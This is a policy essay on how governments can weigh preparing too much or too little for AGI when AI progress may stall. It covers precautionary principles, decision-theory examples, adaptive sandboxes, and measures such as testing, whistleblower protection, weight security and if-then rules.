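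Forethought compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Assuming that people keep control of AI, it estimates that the long-term future is worth 30–50% more with the 2035 date than with 2027, mainly because a very fast transition could leave a handful of people with most of the power. But the 2035 future is worth 55–90% more than the 2045 one. Forethought expects a longer delay to give authoritarian governments more influence, and to expose the world to more years of risk from engineered pandemics and war between great powers before AI can help prevent them. Forethought has limited confidence in these figures, which rest on judgements about how good different futures would be. Somebody less worried about China's influence could reasonably prefer the longest delay.

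Extra years would also be less useful if funding for safety research fell. In both of the British government's slow scenarios, falling investment constrains this research, much of which takes place at the companies that would be cutting costs. Public funding could replace some of the lost money, but researchers would also need continued access to the best models, which a struggling company might no longer want to pay to run.

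If AI stalled, the lost benefits could be large. In its Augmented Growth scenario, where progress continues and people stay involved in most work, the Government Office for Science thinks the economy could grow by as much as a third during the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year. In its Slow Burn scenario, AI's economic legacy might be no greater than that of computers and the internet in the 1990s. The lost benefits would include medical treatments and energy technologies that arrive later or not at all, and some patients would die waiting for treatment.

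Faster progress would not guarantee those gains. Transformation Economy has the same capability score as Augmented Growth, but in it AI replaces workers instead of assisting them. Unemployment rises to recession levels, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and most of the profits leave Britain. Existing models could also deliver some of the benefits during a stall, since hospitals and public offices do not yet make full use of them.

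## How to weigh preparing too much against preparing too little

Officials have to decide whether to guard against preparing too much or too little before they know if AI progress will stall short of AGI. Preparing for AGI that never arrives wastes money and may hold back useful products, but a government that expects a stall and gets rapid progress may face dangerous systems without the staff or legal powers to deal with them.

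### Three forms of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments may act against a possible harm before scientists have proved it is real. Past failures are one reason for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. By the time researchers had established that asbestos caused lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. People disagree about how to turn the idea into a rule.

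The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids anything that might be dangerous until its proponent has shown that it is safe. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on in 1998, leans this way by putting the burden of proof on the proponent. Applied to AGI, the strong form means a ban, which might never end if AGI is impossible or a century away. Developers can't prove the safety of a system that nobody knows how to build, and no number of years without progress would prove that AGI is never coming.

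The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong form of the principle is also "literally paralyzing", because regulation and inaction both carry risks. A ban on AI research might delay a medical treatment, so the strong form would forbid the ban as well as the research. Sunstein thinks people overlook this partly because they dislike losses more than they like equal gains. A patient harmed by an AI system is a visible loss, but nobody can identify the patient who would have lived if a drug had arrived sooner.

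A second form of the precautionary principle takes costs into account. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The European Commission's guidelines of 2000 are more detailed. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, authorities must keep measures proportionate, examine the costs and benefits of both action and inaction, and review measures as the science develops. They may require a producer to prove that a product is safe, but only case by case. Since AGI may never come, a government following these guidelines would start with modest measures, then tighten or drop them as evidence arrived. The guidelines don't cover cases where experts can't agree on even a rough probability.

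The third form reserves special caution for catastrophes. One version uses a rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this is too timid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option worth 7 or 6, depending on events, with one worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore accepts the rule only under four conditions:

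- Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
- The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee.
- The rejected options could end unacceptably.
- The threat is realistic.

AGI meets the first condition fairly well, but the others are disputed. Anyone who expects AGI to cure most diseases cares a lot about the gains. People who think AGI will never come don't see losing control of it as a realistic threat, though they may well accept that criminals could use existing models for a large cyberattack.

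Another version treats human extinction as an infinite loss, which would outweigh any finite benefit however unlikely extinction was. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) find this sound in theory but of little practical help, because AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, and authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research if democracies restricted it. Another flaw is that the argument makes no allowance for a stall. A millionth of an infinite loss is still infinite, so no evidence of a stall could justify relaxing the policy, even if it lowered the chance of AGI from 50% to one in a million.

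### The asymmetry argument

Many people who want governments to prepare for AGI argue simply that preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much, without relying on the precautionary principle. Sarma and colleagues set out the reasoning. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may release dangerous capabilities without safeguards while regulators improvise. If it arrives in 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for testing facilities, skilled staff and monitoring, which are useful anyway.

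Winter and Bullock take this further than most. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend "an almost unlimited amount" of money, effort and political capital on preparing to regulate well. Even if a measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, they argue, the 5% chance of it being useful would justify it a thousand times over, because AI may be the most important invention in history.

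Sarma and colleagues object that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any level of spending, because anyone can defend one more measure by pointing to a possible catastrophe. An example shows where the reasoning goes wrong. If a programme has a 5% chance of producing a benefit worth $100 billion, about a tenth of a percent of one year's world output, its expected benefit is $5 billion. That is a thousand times the cost of a $5 million programme, but only a tenth of the cost of a $50 billion one. AI's importance doesn't determine which case a government faces. Officials have to estimate how much a particular measure would change the outcome, and each additional measure of the same kind usually changes it less.

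Preparing too much also does harm that is easy to miss, partly because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. Sarma and colleagues mention compliance rules that large companies can afford but start-ups can't, barriers to open-source development, and limits on using today's AI for defence. Most of this objection doesn't apply to Winter and Bullock, who would spend freely only on measures that barely affect innovation. But money, experts and political attention are all scarce, so a minister who uses them up on AI has less left for other dangers.

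Winter and Bullock concede that their policies would be mostly redundant if AI plateaued and transformative systems were clearly not on the way. They probably overstate the waste. During a stall, testing staff would still have to deal with automated hacking and with open-weight models catching up with the best closed ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Chisholm and Clarke for "dual purpose" precautions, which do some good even if the main threat never appears. Such measures are much easier to defend when AGI is in doubt, because their value doesn't depend entirely on a catastrophe.

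### Option value and the case for waiting

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A company that owns a building plot, for example, may do better to wait a year to see how demand develops than to build at once. Rinehart (2025) applies this idea to AI law in *The Value of Waiting*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Regulators who hold back can still act later, when they know more. The benefits of a new rule therefore have to exceed its costs by enough to make up for the lost chance to write a better rule later.

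Rinehart denies that waiting would leave AI unregulated. The US federal government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and agencies can use consumer protection law and order product recalls. Critics reply that the risks are too great and the technology is advancing too fast to wait. Rinehart answers that existing tools are robust, that rushed state laws are a poor way to handle speculative risks, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention".

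This is a strong argument against detailed rules for systems that don't exist yet. The United States tried to anticipate problems with home taping in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, but Winter and Bullock note that the personal computer made most of the law obsolete almost at once. The argument is weaker against building expertise, because somebody has to do the detecting that Rinehart recommends, and a product recall can't retrieve a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

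An option is also worth little to a government that can't use it in time. Winter and Bullock value flexibility as much as Rinehart does, but they think governments have to build it. Hiring scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting lawful, flexible powers all take years. If a government begins only when the danger is unmistakable, they expect it to miss the period when a proportionate response would work. It may then regulate harshly and badly because it has nothing better ready.

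Flexibility matters most when a decision can't be undone. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, distinguishes two useful meanings of irreversibility. An irreversible step can take away options that people may want later, or it can destroy something distinctive. Publishing the parameters of a dangerous model is irreversible in the first sense, and the deaths it might cause are irreversible in the second.

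Rules can be hard to reverse too. Winter and Bullock say that regulatory systems tend to persist once governments have committed to them, and that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. A mistaken statute might therefore stay in force for years, and repealing it would not create the companies it had kept from starting. But a legislature that struggles to repeal laws will also struggle to pass them in an emergency, so waiting is less flexible than it looks. The difficulty of repeal also gives governments a reason to prefer preparations that end by default, such as a testing budget that lapses unless legislators renew it.

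### A limit that moves with the evidence

Governments can let development continue up to a limit and move the limit as they learn, so they don't have to choose between waiting and banning. The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo study this policy in *Robust Technology Regulation* (MIT, 2024; revised November 2025).

In one model, a new technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. A firm decides how far to develop it and can't undo any step. The firm accepts more risk than the public would, perhaps because it expects much of the profit and would bear only part of the harm. The firm and the regulator both learn as development proceeds, but the firm learns more, and the regulator doesn't know what the firm has found out.

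The best policy in this model is an "adaptive sandbox". The regulator puts no tax on additional development up to a certain level and forbids any beyond it. It raises the level when its own evidence is reassuring and lowers it when the evidence is worrying. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove three results about this policy:

- It is robust. It gives the regulator the best guaranteed result in the worst case, whatever the firm learns and however much risk it wants to take.
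- It is dominant. It does at least as well in every case, and better in some, than any other policy that is equally robust and doesn't switch back and forth between taxing and rewarding development.
- It is time-consistent. The regulator never has a reason to abandon it halfway, so the policy works even if the regulator can't bind itself in advance.

Because the firm pays no tax below the limit, it reacts fully to bad news. News bad enough to stop a firm that likes risk would also have stopped a more cautious regulator. The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, in which the firm grows more confident because nothing has gone wrong yet, but not confident enough to justify the risk to everyone else.

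Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, and a harmful one has a 10% chance of causing a visible accident at each stage of development. A harmful technology would get through ten stages without an accident about 35% of the time, so after ten such stages the chance that it is harmful has fallen to 8%. A firm willing to run a 25% risk would continue throughout, growing more confident at each stage. If the public would accept only a 5% risk, the firm would still be taking more risk than the public accepts after the tenth stage.

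The sandbox suits a government that doesn't know whether AI will stall. If progress stops below the limit, the limit never restricts anyone. The government must still pay for monitoring, because the regulator needs what it learns to decide whether to move the limit. The result depends on strong assumptions. The model has one firm and a regulator that can see how far the technology has gone and enforce the limit, whereas AI has many developers in rival countries. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that development is irreversible. That is right for published AI models, but a company can withdraw a faulty online service, which makes a hard limit less important.

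Financial regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had set up some kind of sandbox by 2020, and the EU's AI Act, as adopted, required member states to have AI sandboxes by August 2026. These schemes only loosely resemble the sandbox in the model, and Koh and Sanguanmoo say surprisingly little is known about them in theory or practice.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these arguments fit together. A government can wait, restrict AI development now, or build capacity, meaning the staff, information, testing ability and legal powers to act later. The table gives the loss from each choice in two possible futures, in arbitrary units.

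| Policy | Loss if AI stalls | Loss if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 |
| Restrict now | 30 | 20 |
| Build capacity | 3 | 40 |

Restriction causes a loss of 30 in a stall because it blocks useful products for no benefit. It still causes a loss of 20 under rapid progress, since some harm gets through and some benefits arrive late. Capacity causes only a small loss in a stall. Under rapid progress it causes a larger loss than restriction, because the government acts later and some damage happens first.

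If q is the chance of a stall, the expected losses are:

wait = 100(1 − q)

restrict now = 30q + 20(1 − q)

build capacity = 3q + 40(1 − q)

| Chance of a stall | Wait | Restrict now | Build capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 23 | 28.9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 21.5 |
| 70% | 30 | 27 | 14.1 |
| 97% | 3 | 29.7 | 4.1 |

Building capacity has the lowest expected loss when the chance of a stall is between about 43% and 95%. Restriction has the lowest expected loss below that range, and waiting has the lowest above it. Under these numbers, a government that is fairly sure progress will be rapid should restrict now.

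The example also shows a limit of the asymmetry argument. Suppose the loss from waiting under rapid progress were 1,000 instead of 100, and the other losses stayed the same. Waiting would then be the best choice only if the chance of a stall were above 99.7%, but the choice between restricting AI and building the capacity to restrict it would still switch at 43%. A very large possible disaster is a good reason not to wait, but on its own it doesn't settle which of the other two a government should choose.

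Officials who don't trust any probability estimate can compare worst cases. Under maximin, they would choose restriction, whose worst loss is 30, compared with 40 for building capacity and 100 for waiting. Under minimax regret, they would compare how much worse each choice turns out than the best choice for the future that happens. Waiting has a regret of 80 under rapid progress, because the loss from restriction would have been only 20, and restriction has a regret of 30 in a stall. They would choose to build capacity, because its largest regret is only 20.

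Philosophers and economists disagree about which decision rule is truly precautionary. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson prefers maximin because precaution means avoiding the worst outcomes, while Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits that people miss out on. When AGI may never come, minimax regret seems better because it compares the losses from restriction in a stall with the much smaller losses from the other two policies in a stall, whereas maximin compares them only with the losses those policies could cause under rapid progress.

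### When capacity comes too late

In the example so far, capacity is ready when the government needs it. Suppose instead that testing staff are still being recruited when dangerous systems appear, which raises the loss under rapid progress from 40 to 70.

| | Capacity ready in time | Capacity too late |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from building capacity (stall, rapid progress) | 3, 40 | 3, 70 |
| Chance of a stall at which capacity has the lowest expected loss | 43% to 95% | 65% to 91% |
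| Largest regret from building capacity | 20 | 50 |
| Policy with the smallest worst-case regret | Build capacity | Restrict now |

Capacity is now the best choice over a much narrower range, and restriction has the smallest worst-case regret. If the government thinks a stall is as likely as rapid progress, it should still build capacity as long as the chance that capacity will be late is below about 23%.

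The decision therefore depends on how much warning the government gets compared with how long it needs to build capacity. If an agency takes four years to become useful and the first clear signs come 18 months before the danger, the work has to start two and a half years before anyone sees those signs. No one can know when that is, so a government that plans to rely on this capacity should begin straight away.

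Warning time may also be shorter than it looks, because institutions are slow to believe in exponential growth. Winter and Bullock recall that the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that solar power would level off or decline, while it grew by roughly 25% a year for over a decade. An AI ministry that kept predicting a stall could waste its warning time in the same way. Under the shortest forecasts, it would have hardly any to waste. If AI can replace a leading company's researchers in 2027, as some forecasters now expect, an agency that needs three years to prepare will not be ready when that happens.

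Sarma and colleagues accept that many preparations may not be ready in time under the shortest credible forecasts. They conclude that governments should start immediately and prioritise what they can do quickly. The same problem affects policies that seem able to wait. A government can delay paying extra unemployment benefits until people lose their jobs, but finding the money and building retraining programmes takes years of legislation and administration.

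Critics also worry that a government with new powers will use them whether or not it needs to. Winter and Bullock describe this as the danger that regulators given a hammer might "hallucinate nails". They answer that most of their proposals concern information and staff, which are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise the rest. The risk should still be counted. At even odds of a stall, capacity loses its advantage over restriction if it has more than about a 23% chance of leading the government to impose the same restriction needlessly in a stall.

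### Restriction that causes a stall

The example treats the chance of a stall as something a government has to guess, but a strict enough restriction could cause one. Supporters would then say the restriction had prevented a disaster, opponents would say there had never been any danger, and neither side could prove it. Building capacity at least produces evidence, since testing staff learn something about each new model whether or not it proves dangerous.

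Nuclear power is the usual precedent. Winter and Bullock report the argument that excessive regulation made reactors too expensive, and that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people whom cheap nuclear power could have saved. How many of those deaths to blame on regulation is disputable. They count against it only if companies would otherwise have built the reactors, and high construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand also discouraged building. Winter and Bullock also use nuclear technology to make the case for regulation, since hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. Whether AI is more like a reactor or a bomb depends on how capable it becomes, and nobody knows that while a stall is possible.

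Restriction may also fail. If it only moves research to other countries, its loss under rapid progress in the example could be 40 instead of 20. Capacity that is ready in time would then be the better choice at any chance of a stall above zero.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the fullest case that delay is costly in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. In the simplest version of the argument, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for another 1,400 years on average. If it failed, everyone would die at once. With x as the chance of failure, going ahead raises average life expectancy when:

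(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold is so high mostly because of the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%.

In reality, developers could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom's formula for the best delay weighs the yearly fall in risk against the people who die in the meantime. It gives these results:

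| Yearly fall in the risk of catastrophe | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting helps little if safety research barely advances, and a short wait is enough if the research advances very fast. The longest delays make sense when the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace.

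Bostrom thinks a pause is most useful after developers have a system capable of AGI but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the system itself. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, a pause long before AGI exists achieves too little to justify the delay, and even less if AI progress was about to stall anyway. An early pause could also do harm. People might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it mattered. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly once it ended. Or a temporary pause might become a permanent ban.

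The argument has limits, some of which Bostrom points out. It covers only people alive now, and anyone who also cares about future generations will regard extinction as far worse than a few decades of delay. Bostrom doesn't think the analysis supports any particular policy on its own. The model also uses a death rate of one person in 40 each year, or about 200 million people, when the real figure is about 62 million. This overstates the harm from a delay of a few years, though not from one lasting several decades.

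The possibility that AGI will never come does not change the 97% threshold. If superintelligence is impossible, people have 40 years left to live whether it is permitted or banned. The only difference is that a ban would deprive them of useful products. Doubts about AGI therefore weaken Bostrom's case for hurrying as much as they weaken the case for caution.

### Whether to plan mainly for short timelines

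Some people who work on AI risk think planners should concentrate on the possibility that AGI arrives within a few years, because fewer people will have prepared for it and AI is more likely to escape human control if it develops quickly. Preparing too early is also easier to recover from than preparing too late. A planner who prepared for AGI in 2028 still has time to make a new plan if it doesn't arrive then, while one who was counting on 2040 may not have time if it arrives sooner.

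Forethought accepts the first two points but finds the conclusion too simple, because a later date would also give safety work more time to grow. It estimates that the effective altruism movement, which is strongly interested in AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. At 15%, the movement's resources would triple between 2027 and 2035.

What to do also depends on who is deciding. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work now probably achieve most by preparing for full automation of AI research as early as 2027, because few others could help in time. For donors, it favours preparing for a date around 2035, because new organisations can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. Forethought roughly estimates that the future would be worth up to 50% more with the 2035 date. At the top of that range, cutting the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage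 point in the 2035 case does as much good as cutting it by 1.5 points in the 2027 case, or by three points if 2035 is also twice as likely.

A government has specialists and a budget, so it doesn't have to plan around a single date for AGI. Sarma and colleagues recommend that security policy assume the shorter plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would be much worse than testing for it too early. They also want support for research and training to continue whatever the forecasts, since programmes that stop and start lose much of their value.

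How long a measure takes to work is a better guide to when to start it than any forecast date. A three-month measure that helps only if AGI is near is worth taking now, because little is lost if AGI turns out to be distant. Training a generation of specialists won't help in 2028, but a government that waits for forecasts to settle before it starts may not have them in 2036 either. Short timelines are a much weaker reason to adopt a rule that would be expensive if progress stalled and hard to repeal. In 2026, ten months of new results moved one careful group's forecasts by about seven years, and a law that depends on such a forecast could easily outlast it.

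## Policies that work whether AI stalls or speeds up

Governments can rely less on forecasts if they choose measures that are useful however AI develops. In April 2026, the legal scholars Winter and Bullock built a programme on this idea called "radical optionality". They want governments to avoid burdensome rules for now and spend heavily on the ability to regulate well later.

The programme assumes that transformative AI has a real chance of arriving within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. It also assumes that a technology with such military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that governments will need years to build the capacity to provide it. Even a sceptic can accept these assumptions, since someone who is 80% sure of a long stall still sees a one-in-five chance that AI won't stall for long.

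A measure suits both futures if it is worth having even when AI progress stalls and will be ready in time if progress speeds up. Its readiness depends on how long lawmakers take to adopt it and how long it then takes to start working. The table gives a rough judgement of the main proposals.

| Measure | Value if AI stalls | Readiness if AI accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and transparency | High, because existing models still cause harm | Good, because companies already have the information |
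| Whistleblower protection | Fairly high | Good once the law passes |
| Government testing | High while open-weight models catch up | Good only where a testing body already exists |
| Security of model weights | Falls as open-weight models catch up | Poor against foreign states, better against criminals |
| Hiring experts | Fairly high, because they can help other regulators | Poor, unless agencies can borrow staff |
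| Keeping state laws | Moderate | Good, because some laws already exist |

### Reports, publication and audits

A transparency requirement makes a company publish information, so that academics and campaigners, as well as officials, can examine it. A reporting requirement makes a company send information to a government agency, so the information can include trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. Winter and Bullock want both, but would leave reporting to national governments because American states generally can't store and analyse such sensitive material securely.

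The United States nearly adopted a reporting rule. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety test results and how they protected their models from theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes but didn't oppose the basic idea. Some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. A rule that depends on one president's order may therefore be gone when it is needed, even if it can start quickly.

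If AI progress stalled, companies would have fewer new models to report, but they would still have incidents involving old ones to report. Reports on training runs could also help officials tell whether progress had stalled because of a technical limit or because companies were deliberately holding back.

The next step would be audits, which check whether a company's safety policy is good enough and whether the company follows it. Without them, a government knows only what companies choose to report. Audits are a greater burden on companies than writing reports, though Winter and Bullock note that some leading companies have asked for audit requirements.

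### Whistleblower protection

Employees may learn of a danger before their company reports it. California already protects staff who report violations of the law, and its 2025 AI law, SB 53, also protects those who warn of catastrophic risks. But the added protection covers only people whose job is to assess, manage or address such risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may not have it.

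A release may also be dangerous without breaking any law. Winter and Bullock give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. They think a company could probably have legally released a similar model without warning, even though the release might have done serious damage. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would protect staff who tell an agency about a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law. American railway workers already have similar protection. Since August 2026, the European Union has protected people who report violations of the AI Act, but generally not those who report dangers that involve no violation.

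Whistleblower protection is useful whether AI stalls or speeds up because it costs so little. In a stall, companies that are short of money may quietly cut safety work, and their staff would be the first to know. In an acceleration, the most capable systems may stay inside laboratories for months, where outsiders can't see them. The main weakness is that a warning achieves little if nobody at the agency that receives it can judge it.

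### Government testing and the people to do it

If officials test AI models, they don't have to rely on companies' claims about what the models can do. Winter and Bullock want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, more money and make it permanent by law. They also want to subsidise independent testers such as METR and Apollo Research. Hardly anyone opposes this in public. OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar proposals, and Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan had a section on testing. But a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to create a federal testing programme never had a serious chance of passing.

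The shortage of skilled people is harder to fix. Private companies can pay many times a government salary, and Bullock (2026) mentions ten-figure offers from Meta to top researchers. The US government is also slow to hire, and EU bodies face political pressure to balance their staff by nationality. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, shows that a government can do better.

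If AI accelerates in 2027, a new agency that starts recruiting now may not be useful in time. Borrowing people is faster. Winter and Bullock suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. They also suggest changing the law on temporary staff exchanges so that agencies could bring in AI specialists from companies. These experts would sometimes have to judge their own employer's models, so a government would still need some permanent staff.

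A stall would make it easier for governments to recruit testing staff, because laboratories would be losing people. But finance ministries would also be tempted to cut the testing budget. Governments could therefore be least willing to pay for staff when hiring is easiest, unless they have already committed the money.

Countries can share some of the work. British and American testers already exchange results and sometimes test a model together before its release. Winter and Bullock also want governments to clarify that competing laboratories may share certain safety information without breaking antitrust law. This clarification would require only official guidance and could happen quickly.

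### Security of model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights (its parameters) has the model. If a laboratory finds a dangerous ability before release, it can keep the model private until there are defences. It can't do this if a foreign government or criminal group has already stolen the weights.

Winter and Bullock propose detailed voluntary security standards and would make compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts. The Defense Department already requires its contractors to meet cybersecurity standards. The podcast discussion *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) includes such purchasing rules among the jobs of a well-funded testing agency. Governments could also pass on intelligence about who is trying to break in.

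Security against theft probably loses more value in a long stall than any other measure. If open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones, thieves will have little reason to steal a closed model, because they can download one that is about as good. Security would still protect the research needed to restart progress. In an acceleration it could be worth more than any other measure, but it may come too late. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose essays the two scholars discuss, thinks laboratories have little chance of stopping a determined attack by China. Defences against ordinary criminals are easier to build and worth having whether AI stalls or speeds up.

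### Leaving state laws in place

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. In June 2025 Congress considered a bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years. Its supporters reduced the period to five years and added exceptions, but the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

Winter and Bullock accept that Congress should eventually replace many state rules, because companies can't easily follow fifty different sets. They object to removing state laws before there is a federal one. They say Congress had never done that for a new technology. It decided on a national policy for airlines, for example, before it stopped states from interfering.

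The ban's length alone would have been a problem. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would double 30 times in ten years and 15 times in five. A ban that long makes sense only if nobody will learn anything important in the meantime. If AI stalls, keeping state laws is worth less, because Congress would have time to write a national standard and the cost of inconsistent rules could build up. But Congress would then know from experience which laws were burdensome and could replace them one by one.

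### Whether a plateau would make the measures redundant

Winter and Bullock concede that a plateau would make most of their measures redundant, but this holds only once it is clear that transformative AI is not coming soon. A plateau alone would not make that clear, so governments in a stall would probably spend years unsure whether they still needed the measures.

A stall would also affect the purpose of each measure differently. Some work on weight security would lose its purpose, as would reports on giant training runs, because nobody would be starting them. Testing would shift from new closed models to cheap open ones, and technical staff could help hospital or banking regulators with AI already used in their sectors. Whistleblower protection would hardly change. The concession therefore seems too broad, though it holds for spending that only makes sense if extremely powerful systems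 are close. For instance, a government that had bought computing facilities solely to test superintelligence would have wasted much of the money.

### Objections to building up government power

An agency may be more likely to use new powers needlessly in a stall, when a large staff has less to do and a light reporting duty could gradually become a heavy one. Winter and Bullock rely on supervision by elected politicians as the safeguard, but that could also weaken, because politicians may lose interest in AI once it stops improving. Limits written into the law would be more dependable.

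Flexible rules can also weaken democratic control. An agency can update a rule faster than a legislature can, and faster still if it skips public consultation, but voters then have less say. The US Supreme Court has limited how much power Congress can give agencies. Winter and Bullock reply that an unprepared government is more likely to do something undemocratic in a crisis. They point to Aschenbrenner's prediction that the American government will take over AGI development in a secret project, perhaps from 2027 or 2028. This is a strong reply, but they are comparing their plan with one of the worst alternatives. A legislature could decide in advance which emergency steps an agency may take and how soon elected members must approve them.

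A more serious worry is that a government might use its capacity to entrench itself and punish its opponents. For this reason, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their programme. They cite the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which the government appears to have used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against an American company because of legal positions the company took in a contract negotiation. Yet a government might need the same powers in a real emergency, for example to make a company change a dangerous model. They have no full solution, but one of their ideas is to let officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, and to test that the systems do so.

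They also argue that being good at testing models gives a government little power over its citizens. That is mostly right, though an agency whose leaders the president can fire at will could publish or withhold results for political reasons. A reader commenting on Bullock's article points out that the Supreme Court ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer and competition regulator, on 29 June 2026. The reader thinks this makes it very hard to build the expert staff that the plan needs. Sarma and colleagues recommend that universities, civil society, governments and international partners all check AI forecasts, so that the work stays independent and doesn't rely on any one institution. Spreading out model testing in the same way would help by making results harder to suppress.

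Other critics think private organisations could do most of the regulating. The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed that the government license private regulators, which AI companies could choose to join. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have a similar plan. Private regulators could pay staff better than a ministry and change their rules faster. But both plans still need a government office with the expertise to judge which regulators are competent. Private regulators also can't force a company to join. Winter and Bullock expect that, with many billions of dollars at stake, some company would eventually ignore a voluntary standard.

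Bullock also counts liability law as a compatible tool. If companies had to pay for the harm their models caused, and to insure against it, they would have a reason to be careful. Liability would work well if AI stalled, because courts would have years to decide what counts as careless, but badly if progress sped up. In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, Ball expects lawsuits in 2030 to move no faster than today's, and a three-year court case can't restrain a company whose models change every few months.

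### The case for binding limits now

People who want a ban or a licensing system object instead that measures which help in every future may not be enough in the most dangerous one. Winter and Bullock reply that an international ban on frontier AI or a halt to data centres has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so supporters of either should back radical optionality in the meantime.

This answer is persuasive about the most drastic proposals but weaker about moderate ones. Five months after the essay came out, US senators were negotiating over a power to block unsafe models. None of the essay's main measures lets an agency stop a release. Suppose CAISI tested a model in March 2027 and found that it could shut down power grids. If the company refused to delay the release, officials might have to ask Congress for a new law or stretch an old emergency power. The two scholars want to avoid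 stretching emergency powers.

Waiting also has a political downside. Ball supports "no regrets" policies, which are useful given what is already known about AI, and is reluctant to regulate on the basis of breakthroughs that haven't happened. But Ball predicts in the same essay that AI politics will become coarser and more populist. A reader replied that good policies may become harder to pass while governments wait to learn which policies are wise.

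The best answer to these critics is a law that grants a binding power to be used only once there is evidence of danger. Such a law would restrict nobody if AI progress stalled, but would already be in place if progress sped up.

### If-then rules

An if-then commitment is a rule that takes effect only if a specified event happens. For example, if independent testers found that a model could break into well-defended computer systems without help, the developer would have to restrict access to the model until software companies had fixed the flaws. Legislators can debate such a rule calmly in advance, and companies know what to expect.

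The difficulty is choosing the trigger. It has to go off early enough for people to respond, which depends on how fast AI is improving:

trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

The table applies this to the length of tasks AI can complete and gives the trigger as a fraction of the level at which danger begins.

| Time needed to respond | If task length doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
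|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% | 74% |
| 12 months | 13% | 30% |
| 24 months | 1.6% | 9% |

Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can manage tasks of 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks. An agency that needed three months to respond could wait until AI managed tasks of about 950 hours. One that needed two years would have to start at 25 hours, a level AI passed in 2026. If the estimate of AI's abilities could be wrong by a factor of two, the agency would also have to halve its trigger. If-then rules therefore suit responses that take weeks or months. For anything that takes years, such as training specialists, the trigger would be so low that a government might as well start now.

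A low trigger is also more likely to go off when the danger never comes. If AI stalled at 100-hour tasks, the 25-hour trigger would have been a false alarm, and the 950-hour trigger would never have gone off. Early triggers should therefore start only cheap steps that are easy to reverse, such as extra testing.

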